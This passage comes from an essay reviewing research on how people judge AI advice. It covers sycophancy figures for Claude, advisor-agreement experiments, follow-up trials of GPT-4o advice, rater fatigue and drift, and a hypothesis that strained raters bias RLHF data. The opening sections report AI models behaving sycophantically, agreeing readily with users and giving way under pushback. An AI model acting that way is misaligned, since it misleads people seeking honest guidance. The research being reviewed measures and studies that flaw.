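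Anthropic reports much lower rates for Claude in the conversations about personal guidance described earlier. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9 percent of them overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier, itself a version of Claude, produced these figures, and staff checked only a small subset by hand. They aren't comparable with the 51 percent, because that figure covers people whom a vote had already judged to be in the wrong, and most people who ask Claude for guidance have not been judged that way. The classifier also has only one side's account of a quarrel, so it can detect that Claude agreed readily but not whether the agreement was justified.

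Anthropic noticed that people push back more in relationship conversations (21 percent, against 15 percent on average elsewhere) and that Claude gives way more under pressure (18 percent sycophancy with pushback, 9 percent without). However, these figures explain very little of the gap between domains. If pushback had the same effect everywhere, the extra pushback would add

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) = 0.5 percentage points

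to the rate for relationships, which is 16 points above the overall rate. Either pushback works much better on Claude when the subject is a partner, or something else about these conversations matters more.

The company then trained newer models on artificial relationship conversations, with another instance of Claude grading the replies. On a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. The test started from real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which may exaggerate the improvement because it selects for the older models' failures. Anthropic says it cannot attribute the drop to the new training data, since many other things changed between the two models.

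### Choosing an adviser without learning who was right

It isn't foolish to trust people who agree with us. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), explain that agreement can be a useful clue to accuracy. Imagine someone who gets 71 percent of a series of two-choice questions right. If an adviser forms an independent opinion and is right a share *a* of the time, they will agree on this share of the questions:

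agreement = 0.71 × a + 0.29 × (1 − a)

An adviser who is right 60 percent of the time will agree with this person on 54 percent of questions, and one who is right 90 percent of the time will agree on 67 percent. Over enough questions, the person could identify the better adviser without learning any of the correct answers.

This fails when the adviser hears the person's opinion first. A perfect adviser would agree with the person 71 percent of the time. A flatterer who repeats the person's opinion would score higher on agreement, because they would agree every time, but would be right only 71 percent of the time. An AI assistant can do the same whenever a question reveals which answer the user hopes for.

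Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 360 people. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or whether a twentieth-century event happened before or after a given date. They first worked with two computerised advisers in turn, and then chose between them on each question. Three experiments paired an accurate adviser with a less accurate one, three paired an agreeable adviser with a less agreeable one, and three made people choose between accuracy and agreement. In some of the date experiments, participants learned after each question whether their final answer was correct.

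Even without this feedback, participants could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also tended to prefer advisers who agreed with them. When the choice was between an accurate adviser and one who agreed with them, participants who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the preferences of those without feedback varied widely from person to person.

Feedback helped a great deal, but it came within seconds and left no room for argument. A person who asks whether to give up work for their father's sake may wait years and still not know whether the advice was good. Quarrels and family decisions also involve a person's self-image, unlike judgments about dots, and people may be more strongly drawn to advice that agrees with them in those cases, though these experiments did not measure that.

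### Two or three weeks after the conversation

Kumar's raters had to predict which advice would help in the long run. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) instead followed up with people who had received advice. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. GPT-4o's instructions varied in how much they stressed safety, how concrete they asked the advice to be, and whether they included personal details about the participant. The control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests. About 95 percent of participants returned two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

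| Outcome | Advice groups compared with the hobby group |
|---|---|
| Reported following the advice | 75.6 percent against 59.5 percent |
| Said that advice they followed made them feel better | No detectable difference |
| Well-being straight after the conversation | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |

The well-being score combines ten questionnaires. If its standard deviation is close to 1, as is usual for scores of this kind, the last row shows that any average benefit over talking about hobbies is very small.

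This result doesn't rule out a benefit over not talking to a chatbot, because every group talked to one. The hobby group also received advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5 percent of that group reported following it. A single 20-minute conversation may also be too little to change how people feel three weeks later, even if the advice was good.

Without the hobby group as a control, two results could easily have been wrongly attributed to GPT-4o. In every group, roughly 6 to 8 percent of participants got worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, by enough to cross the threshold for clinical concern. Among participants who discussed personal problems, well-being rose by 0.11 more in those who followed GPT-4o's advice than in those who did not, but in the hobby group this difference was 0.17. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel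 better, whatever the advice was.

Although the trial was large, it provides limited evidence about the quality of advice because GPT-4o wrote all of it. The closest it came to comparing better and worse advice was testing whether giving GPT-4o personal details made a difference. When GPT-4o had these details, 77.7 percent of participants reported following its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not, and well-being at follow-up was higher by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). Both effects were small, and the instructions about safety and concreteness had no detectable effect on either outcome.

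In the trial, people who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Those who found the advice surprising were also slightly more likely to report following it. Once the analysis included these answers, ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. However, people reported their own behaviour, and those who remember saying they would follow the advice may feel some pressure to say they did.

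### A decision about real money

Cheung and co-authors recorded what people decided instead of asking them about it. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from 572, some of whom served as human advisers. The rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, they discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or a human adviser, or received no advice. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

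The chatbot's lead in the ratings was large, at 0.89 to 0.98 standard deviations for rationality, trustworthiness, and how convincing and how good its advice was. At 0.9, a randomly chosen person who talked to the chatbot would give the higher rating about 74 percent of the time. The donations looked like this:

| Advice from | Average donation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
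| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but they may not be zero. The chatbot group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, and the published test (t = −1.59) implies a standard error of about £2.90. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a reduction of about £10, a third of the average donation, to an increase of about £1. The paper's Bayesian analysis gave only weak evidence that this difference was zero.

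The two kinds of adviser may have had similar effects partly because they recommended similar amounts. When they named a figure, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the people £35.90. But when the researchers asked the chatbot to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Anyone who had tested it only with isolated questions would have expected very different advice.

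Participants decided how much to donate right after the chat, so this experiment does not show whether the advice had a delayed effect. The size of a donation also cannot be used to score the advice, because there is no correct amount. Someone who keeps all the money after a helpful conversation about her debts may have received excellent advice.

### Ratings revised after two days

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to rate the same reply twice. Eight regular users of AI assistants installed a browser extension for two weeks. After a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel or careers, the extension prompted them to rate it on five-point scales. If they later opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the conversation again and prompted them to say whether they would change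 their ratings. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| | Ratings changed | Up | Down | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | > 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | > 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most changes were for the worse, counting a higher harmfulness score as worse. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not be significant after correcting for the five tests.

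The p-value of 0.068 for clarity looks odd. If 29 separate conversations had all moved in the same direction, p would be far below 0.001. The usual approximation gives 0.068 when there are only four differences, all with the same sign. The team probably compared averages for each participant, a sensible way to handle repeated ratings by the same person, but one that leaves almost no data.

Interviews with the participants are more informative about why ratings changed. Some people tried the advice and were disappointed. One participant needed help from YouTube to follow a recipe, though she had not rated that conversation in the study. Others checked the advice. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then lowered her rating when she learned that the policy no longer existed. Another raised his scores for relevance and accuracy after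 reading several research papers for a school project.

The repeated surveys also made the participant who tried the recipe more critical, because they led her to notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her. Her own standard changed, and the study cannot separate such rater drift from what people learned by using the advice. The researchers also mention hindsight bias, which makes a poor result seem more foreseeable than it was. To separate these causes, a study would need some participants to re-rate replies they had neither used nor checked.

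Homework made up 69 percent of the conversations, and relationships made up only a small share. In two days, people can find out that a policy no longer exists, but not whether they were right to leave a job.

### The trouble with judging advice by results

Results are also a noisy way to compare advisers. A person who took unpaid leave on good advice may still lose his job because the firm went bankrupt. Suppose one assistant's advice about caring for a parent leads to a good outcome for 80 percent of people and another's for 50 percent. If one person follows each, the person with the worse assistant gets the better outcome 10 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.5). Half the time both people get the same outcome, and the comparison doesn't show which assistant is better.

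Large samples average out bad luck, but realistic differences require very large ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 55 percent good outcomes, a trial needs about

7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

people for each assistant. It then has to find them again. If 60 percent of people did well, but 90 percent of those answer the follow-up survey and only 70 percent of the rest do, the apparent success rate is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28), or 66 percent. That error is larger than the difference the trial was meant to detect, and it will distort the comparison unless both groups lose people in the same way. Luettgau and colleagues did well to keep 95 percent for three weeks. Levitt's coin-toss study lost many more between two months and six, which was when the effect appeared.

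Self-report also introduces errors among those who answer. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered their actions or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The answer "I followed the advice" also doesn't distinguish someone who changed careers from someone who made one phone call.

It would be a mistake to discard ratings and wait for results. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants could tell better advisers from worse ones to some extent without knowing the answers, and the stated intentions in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues predicted what people later reported doing. Ratings can also capture things that matter even if they don't change the outcome. A daughter whose father is dying may get no usable advice from a conversation and still be glad that the reply showed an understanding of her situation. She is the best judge of that, and a well-being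 questionnaire three weeks later could easily miss it.

Flattery can make people feel understood too, so it helps to rate flattery and feeling understood separately rather than with a single thumbs-up. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. If a rater asked for advice about a conflict with her brother, for example, she can report whether she felt understood, and someone else can check whether the reply considered his side.

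## How seeing many responses in one session can change a rater's preferences

Almost every rating reported so far is an average over a whole session. Kumar and colleagues, for example, found that people preferred their original model to its imitations, counting the first post a rater read as much as the fourth. If preferences change as the rater reads, the average may describe neither someone new to the replies nor someone who has tired of them.

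A direct test for an exposure effect would randomly assign what raters read, then give them all the same final choice. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, but no one seems to have published one with people rating AI advice. Temkit did something similar with model judges, whose verdicts shifted after only five earlier verdicts, but that result is weak evidence about people. The evidence about people is indirect and comes from other kinds of labelling or from advice studies with a different purpose.

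### What could change while a rater reads

Assistants tend to repeat themselves. Kumar and colleagues print excerpts from 16 replies to a husband who takes fatty food away from his wife, each from a different version of their model or a different set of instructions. Four of the excerpts credit him with acting out of care, and two of those call it "commendable". A rater who reads many such replies may start to react to the repetition as well as to the advice.

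Familiarity can change a rater's preferences. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1968 that people come to like things by seeing them repeatedly. Later meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, found that liking can fall again after many exposures. It is uncertain how well this applies to advice, because the experiments usually repeat the same word or picture, while a rater sees the same formula with new content. The formula may also become boring. Boredom could offset the effect of familiarity, so a preference could look steady while both are influencing it.

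Contrast with neighbouring replies can also affect ratings, as it may have in the r/getdisciplined study. Raters can also learn what to look for. Someone may notice on the third post that an assistant praises everybody, and then notice the praise in every later reply. The rating form can have a similar effect, since a statement about honesty prompts raters to look for dishonesty. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, cite earlier research in which merely asking people to reflect on their values changed the priorities they reported.

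Finally, raters get tired and take less care. These explanations make different predictions about a style that wins 60 percent of comparisons with fresh raters:

| Cause | What happens to the 60 percent | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Rises, then may fall | Styles seen often gain more than styles seen rarely |
| Boredom | Falls, possibly below 50 | Recovers after a break or a run of varied replies |
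| Contrast | Depends on the other replies | Changes as soon as the neighbouring replies change |
| Learning | Rises or falls | Affects any reply with the same feature and survives a break |
| Fatigue | Moves towards 50 | Answers to all replies become faster and more alike |

Fatigue alone should not reverse raters' preference between two styles, because someone who has stopped paying attention picks each style half the time. Fatigue could reverse the preference only if tired raters adopt a shortcut that works against the style they preferred, such as always choosing the shorter reply.

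### Why random order is not enough

A simple model separates the changes that matter for a comparison from those that don't:

score = response quality + rater severity + position in session + (source × position) + noise

"Response quality" here means the average score that fresh raters would give. The position term is a change that affects every source alike, such as a rater becoming stricter during the session. The source × position term, called an interaction, is any additional change that affects one source more than another.

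Evaluators usually show replies in random order, so that each source appears early and late about equally often. Suppose fresh raters would give style A 5.5 out of 7 and style B 5.0. Every score drops by 0.1 for each reply the rater has already read, and A's drops by a further 0.2. Over ten positions, a reply has on average 4.5 others before it, so the averages are

A: 5.5 − (4.5 × 0.1) − (4.5 × 0.2) = 4.15

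B: 5.0 − (4.5 × 0.1) = 4.55

The position term lowers both styles' scores by 0.45 points, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The interaction lowers A's score by another 0.9 points, which turns its lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.4. Randomizing the order balances the position effect across the two styles, but it doesn't remove the interaction. Adding more raters wouldn't remove it either, and would only make the estimate of the deficit more precise.

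When raters choose between two replies, the position term cannot affect the result at all, because even a very strict rater has to pick one. The interaction still can. Suppose that A wins 60 percent of first comparisons and loses 3 percentage points with each further one:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins (%) | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 | 39 | 36 | 33 |

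Over ten comparisons A wins 46.5 percent, and the study reports that people prefer B. Fresh raters preferred A by a clear margin. For a session of n comparisons the average is

60 − 3 × (n − 1) / 2

which gives 51 percent for seven comparisons and 49.5 percent for eight. Two teams could test the same styles on equally good raters and reach opposite verdicts because one of them asked for one more comparison.

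Real sessions differ by much more than that. Raters in the r/getdisciplined study judged replies to two posts, those in the persona-collapse study to four, and the psychiatrists who worked for Jafari and colleagues scored 360 replies each. If A lost 3 points per comparison, it would average 58.5 percent over two posts and 55.5 percent over four. At that rate A would reach zero at the twenty-first comparison, so any real effect of this size must level off.

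Position in the session is also only a proxy for what the rater has seen. If boredom with A's formula causes the decline, the decline depends on how many of A's replies the rater has read, not on how many replies they have read in total. A rater who compares A with B ten times reads A's formula ten times, while one who reads ten replies drawn evenly from five assistants reads it only twice and may still like it at the end.

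### Whether the later preference is a mistake

The decline from the initial 60 percent may also be informative, because people who use an assistant every day see its formula repeatedly too. A rater's tenth comparison may be a better guide to how a reply strikes a regular user than the first, which shows how it strikes a newcomer.

Which figure matters then depends on who reads the replies. Suppose 30 percent of an assistant's replies go to newcomers and 70 percent to regular users who feel as the raters do at their tenth comparison. Style A would win

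0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 33 = 41.1 percent

of comparisons among the people who receive the advice. The study's average of 46.5 percent is closer to this than the first impression is, but only by luck, because the length of the session decided how much weight each stage received. A developer who trained on first comparisons alone would reward the formula, and regular users would then have to read it every day.

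A rater near the end of a session differs from a regular user, however. The rater might read ten replies in about half an hour, while the user might read them over a month and so may get bored more slowly. The rater is also reading about strangers. A woman asking whether to leave her job for her father's sake has a reason to read past a stale opening sentence, and she might welcome sympathy even in the tenth reply if she is having a bad day. But some users have read thousands of replies, far more than any rater sees in a session.

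The cause of the change also matters. If the raters turned against A because they learned that it invents details, as Kumar and colleagues' model sometimes did, their last judgments would be better informed than their first. If they turned against it because they were tired and had begun picking the shorter reply, their last judgments would be less reliable. Either cause could produce the same decline from 60 to 33 percent. Contrast is harder to classify, because it is an artefact for someone who uses one assistant but part of ordinary experience for someone who puts every question to two.

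### What the persona-collapse study can show

Kumar and colleagues' study is a good place to look for such effects because each rater in Study 1 read 24 replies. By the fourth post, raters had already read nine replies that the original model wrote with or without extra instructions.

The statistical model for the ratings did allow for position. For each of the five statements, it included:

- which version of the model wrote the reply
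- which kind of website the post came from
- the rater's earlier use of language models
- the rater's experience of giving advice
- whether the post was the first, second, third or fourth in the session

It also allowed for some raters being harsher than others and some situations attracting lower scores. The adjustment for post position is the same for every version, so it corresponds to the position term in the formula above. The description lists no interaction between version and position. The paper's comparisons average over all four posts, so they can't show whether the original model's lead grew or shrank from one post to the next. The post's position also doesn't indicate whether a reply came first or sixth among the replies to that post.

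The analysis of the rankings uses the same variables, but its outcome is whether another version outranked the original model, so post position has a different meaning. If outranking the original becomes more or less common as the session goes on, raters' relative preferences are changing, which is an interaction in the sense used here. The test is crude because it applies the same adjustment for post position to all the other versions. If one version gained on the original and another lost as much, the two changes would cancel.

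An average over four posts can easily hide a change in raters' preferences. In Study 2, raters ranked the two-stage model above the original for longer-term help 56.3 percent of the time. Although nothing suggests that this happened, the two-stage model could have won 63.8 percent of rankings on the first post, 58.8 on the second, 53.8 on the third and 48.8 on the fourth. The average would be the same, but raters would have ended the session slightly preferring the original.

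Adding the interaction to the analysis would cost nothing, but it would probably not settle the matter. With Study 2's 159 raters and four posts each, the standard error of the change per post is roughly

0.5 / √(159 × 5) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

where 0.5 is the standard deviation of a result that is either a win or a loss, and 5 is the sum of the squared distances of the positions 1 to 4 from their midpoint. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a steady change, the study would need one of about 5 points per post. It would detect a change of 3 points, the size in the invented example, only about 40 percent of the time. A result of "no significant interaction" would be weak evidence that preferences held still.

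The study is more informative about inattention. Kumar and colleagues published the results of Study 1 both with and without the 21 people who had rushed, which meant spending less than 15 seconds on more than half of their rating screens. For tone, the imitation model that had learned only the human reply scored 1.94 points below the original among the remaining 178 raters and 1.77 points below it among all 199. The hurried raters must therefore have seen a gap of about

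(199 × 1.77 − 178 × 1.94) / 21 = 0.33 points

For the hurried raters, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.71 for honesty and 0.35 for harm, compared with 1.47 and 1.20 among the other raters. These values are rough because the published gaps come from a statistical model, not simple averages. The hurried raters saw differences in the same direction but much smaller, which matches the fatigue pattern in the table above. However, they may have rushed from the first screen, in which case their ratings show the effect of carelessness but are not evidence that raters become careless during a session.

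Study 2 contains a plainer sign of it. The ranking screen initially listed the replies in the order in which the rater had read them, and 17 of the 159 raters left that order unchanged in all eight rankings. Four replies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a rater whose preferences were unrelated to the display order would leave it unchanged all eight times about once in 24⁸, or 110 billion, attempts. Most of the 17 presumably did not rank anything. If the display order was random, their rankings are random too, and excluding them would raise the two-stage model's 56.3 percent to about 57 percent. The correction is small, but it involves about a tenth of the raters in a study with a median length of only 22 minutes.

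### Tiredness and habit in other labelling work

Researchers have looked for changes in raters more often in tasks with simpler answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native Setswana speakers, label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, in batches over about ten weeks. To check whether the students had slipped into "autopilot", repeating one label without thinking, the team measured the average length of runs of identical labels. It rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students.

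Runs of that length do not require autopilot. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run is

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of the labels)

The final dataset is about 15 percent positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral. Labels in random order with that mix would form runs of identical labels averaging 1.62 tweets, while a mix of 10, 30 and 60 percent would give an average of 1.85. The students may therefore simply have chosen one label more often towards the end, perhaps because they had begun to call doubtful tweets neutral, which would be a change in their standard, or because the later tweets were more alike. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would distinguish a changed mix from mindless repetition.

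Speed is not a clear sign of fatigue either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth main batch. The largest increase in speed came between the first and second batches, when the students still agreed with one another very well, so it looks more like practice than fatigue. Agreement fell most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off. A rating study that excludes people for speeding up may therefore lose those who have learned the task. Because these batches stretched over weeks, the study is better evidence about a long project than about a single sitting.

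*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) comes closer to studying a single session. It examines CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that people gave to small photographs of animals and vehicles. Nine annotators who had passed the attention checks still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. However, Mou and colleagues selected these nine because their accuracy fell, and some declines like this will occur by chance in any large group. If 1,000 annotators each labelled 200 photographs with a constant 90 percent chance of being right, about seven would appear to lose more than 10 points between halves, and about seven would appear to gain as much. To tell whether the nine declines reflect fatigue, a reader would need to know how many annotators were checked and how many of them improved.

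Their other example concerns 197 radiologists at a workshop. Specificity, the share of cancer-free mammograms that readers correctly clear, was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. A radiologist who grows more cautious will send more healthy women for further tests and may also catch more cancers. Specificity alone cannot distinguish greater caution from a loss of skill.

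Mou and colleagues use these cases to argue for a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and relies on the expert less when it drops. The system can measure accuracy because each photograph has a correct label. Someone monitoring a rater of advice would see only that her scores had changed, and couldn't tell whether she was tired or had noticed a fault she had missed before.

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, asked 37 people to follow written directions through virtual buildings assembled from photographs, 11,886 times in all, or about 320 times per person. Their performance stayed consistent over time, with no sign that they were adapting to the task. This suggests that repeating a task hundreds of times doesn't always measurably change how well people do it.

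It tells us less about ratings, because reaching the right spot in a building is something a program can verify. The same people also rated the directions from 1 to 5 according to how many mistakes they thought there were, and these opinions did not always match their success:

| Directions | Reached the goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 75.1% | 4.25 |
| Written by people, with direction words swapped | 58.9% | 3.67 |
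| Written by EnvDrop, a neural model | 47.7% | 3.83 |

People got lost more often with EnvDrop's directions than with the sabotaged human ones, but rated EnvDrop's slightly higher. If opinions and performance can differ this much at a single moment, steady performance over 320 attempts does not show that opinions also held steady.

### A conversation that briefly changed people's priorities

Ratings depend partly on the rater's values, which a conversation with an AI assistant may temporarily change. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 200 adults in the United States. In each of three rounds, participants read someone's real dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read a fixed set of considerations produced using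 the same three models. The researchers instructed the models not to recommend a decision and did not mention values in the instructions.

Afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had only read. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, depending on the model, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. At this size, a randomly chosen person from the conversation group would be more focused on personal interests than one from the reading group about 60 to 64 percent of the time. Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement. In the third round, when nobody had access to a model, the difference was close to zero.

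Such a shift could affect how a rater judges replies to the question about leaving a job to care for a father. A rater who has just become a little more concerned with achievement might favour a reply that protects the career. This link to ratings is a guess, because the experiment did not ask anyone to rate replies, and the advice that participants wrote did not become detectably more alike.

Most raters also resemble the comparison group more than the participants who conversed with a model, since they read finished replies and cannot respond. The experiment compares conversation with reading, so it does not measure how reading alone affects people's priorities. It is more relevant to evaluations in which people chat with an assistant and then score the conversation. Those raters could not be relied on to report the influence, because participants' opinions of the models did not predict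 whose priorities had changed.

Researchers can miss an exposure effect if they measure it too late. Had Rahman and colleagues measured values only after the next task, they would have found almost nothing. But they also cite an experiment in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments for two weeks. That chatbot had instructions to persuade, and neutral chats changed nothing.

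### A hypothesis about strained raters

A rater's preferences may depend on working conditions as well as on what the rater has just read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing work could change which replies annotators prefer, and that models trained on those preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could then learn them. They present this as a hypothesis, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, and make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

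The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. In the standard model of preferences, each reply has a score, and the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores depend on the rater's state. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.4 higher than a comforting one with rested raters and 0.8 lower with strained raters. Rested raters then pick the candid reply 60 percent of the time and strained raters 31 percent. If half the judgments come from strained raters, the candid reply wins 45 percent overall, and a reward model trained on the data will learn to prefer the comforting one. Collecting ten times as many judgments under the same conditions would give 45 percent again, whereas ordinary noise tends to cancel as the data grow because its errors go in both directions.

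Strain that many raters share causes a second problem. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, their judgments carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. A developer who counted all 100 as independent would be far too confident in the result. High agreement between the raters would be no reassurance either, since people who have all shifted in the same direction still agree with one another.

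One pattern in the Setswana study would fit this idea, though it has other possible explanations. The three students' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.98 on tweets they had all labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets where more than a day separated the first label from the last. People who work at the same moment may share a state of mind. But the students also did the early batches closer together in time, so the tweets they labelled within a minute may mostly come from the period when they were fresh and had just discussed the rules. An agreement of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral was often unclear. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students labelling the same tweets in the same minute could easily have been in the same room and able to talk.

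The weakest step in the hypothesis is the first one, that strain changes which advice people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who review harmful content, with much less about people who rank supportive replies. They suggest that strain could affect the rankings if workers move between the two kinds of task, or if the replies and conversations they rank are themselves distressing. They propose looking for intense emotional validation in models' replies as a sign of this effect, but say that this measure has not yet been shown to be reliable or valid. Even if a model did reply that way, users' clicks or a developer's deliberate choice could explain it just as well.

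Existing preference data can rarely show whether a rater's preferences changed during a session. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets typically record the prompt, the two replies and the choice, often with a time. They do not reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit what the rater had already seen, how long they had been working and when they last took a break. Without the rater's identity and the order of the replies, researchers cannot compare a rater's early choices with later ones.

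## Unchanged work judged again weeks or months later

If an assistant's ratings fall between March and September, the advice may have got worse or the raters may have become harder to please. Researchers can help tell which by having people judge something unchanged again. In two recent studies that did this, scientists judging research ideas may have become slightly more generous after a few weeks, while the public became a good deal harsher on chatbots over 15 months.

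### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen surveyed researchers at Duke University twice, typically about three weeks apart (*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 2025). Like open-ended advice, a research idea can't be checked quickly, since it can take years of work to find out whether it was any good.

Each survey contained seven ideas in random order. Six came from an AI system, and the seventh, which was the same in both surveys, came from somebody else's published paper in the participant's field. Nobody told the participants that an idea would be repeated. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality, clarity and how easy it would be to carry out, and then gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

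The repeated idea was there to check a claim about the AI system. GPT-4o had written 100 ideas for each participant, and a model judge had picked six of them for the first survey using weights the team had chosen. After the survey, the team rescaled the judge's score for each quality to match people's scores and used people's ratings to estimate how much each quality counted towards the overall score. The adjusted judge then picked six ideas from the same 100 for the second survey.

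If the second six scored higher, the obvious conclusion would be that the judge had learned what scientists like. But the scores would also rise if the scientists had become more generous. To allow for this, the team used a *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the repeated idea's score from the change in the AI ideas' scores. Take an invented participant:

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
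|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, average | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| Repeated idea | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |

corrected gain = 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4

This participant rated the second set of AI ideas 0.6 points higher than the first, but also rated an unchanged idea one point higher in the second survey. By that more generous standard, the new AI ideas did slightly worse than the old ones.

The real results went the same way. An earlier version of the analysis left out three of 60 participants for extreme inconsistency, while the current one keeps all 63:

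| | 57 participants | All 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated idea | +0.61 (p = 0.005) | +0.44 (p = 0.121) |
| AI ideas, uncorrected | +0.28 | +0.29 |
| AI ideas, corrected | −0.33 (p = 0.211) | −0.15 (p = 0.611) |

The team could have reported that adjusting the judge improved the ideas by almost 0.3 points, but that improvement disappears once they account for the repeated idea.

### How much the repeated idea proves

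The evidence for the title's claim that scientific judgment drifts is weaker than it first looked. With all 63 participants, the average rise of 0.44 points has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.1 to +1.0. Zhang and colleagues ran the analysis eight times, once with everyone included and seven times with different rules for excluding outliers, and only one analysis gave a statistically significant rise. Several of the rules excluded the same people, so the eight analyses used only four different samples.

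One person makes a large difference. Leaving out a single participant lowers the average rise from 0.44 to 0.31, which means that this person's score for the repeated idea went up by about

63 × 0.44 − 62 × 0.31 = 8.5 points

on a ten-point scale. It's hard to say whether someone like that should count. The change might be a slip, or it might be an extreme case of what the study set out to measure.

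The study gives much better evidence that individual scientists are inconsistent. The intraclass correlation between a person's two scores for the same idea was 0.586, and the team calculated that an individual's score would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change of mind. Most of this inconsistency is not drift in the sense used here, because some people's scores rose and others' fell.

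The corrected result is also less conclusive than "no improvement" suggests. Its p-value implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.8 to +0.5, so adjusting the judge could have improved the ideas by half a point. The study had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain only if the gain was about 0.85 points or more. Most of the uncertainty comes from the repeated idea, since each participant had only one and any noise in its two scores directly affects the correction.

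The subtraction also assumes that whatever raised the repeated idea's score would have raised the new ideas' scores too. This is reasonable if the scientists had become more generous in general. But if they liked the repeated idea better because they had seen it before, the correction subtracts too much, since most of the other ideas may have been new to them.

The team ran a small check on 24 other researchers, who rated the same seven ideas in both surveys. Their scores rose by 0.13 points on average (−0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that repeating the procedure doesn't raise scores by itself. But this group was also rating unchanged ideas for a second time, just as in the main study when it found its rise. If scientists become more generous over a few weeks, this group should have too. The check is too small to rule out a rise of 0.44, but it doesn't support one.

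The adjusted judge might also have failed because the team fitted it to the ratings of 41 faculty members, whose preferences may differ from those of other raters. Of the 63 people who completed both surveys, 42 were postdocs, students or research staff. The fit was weak too, since the judge's correlation with people's first-survey scores rose only from 0.19 to 0.32.

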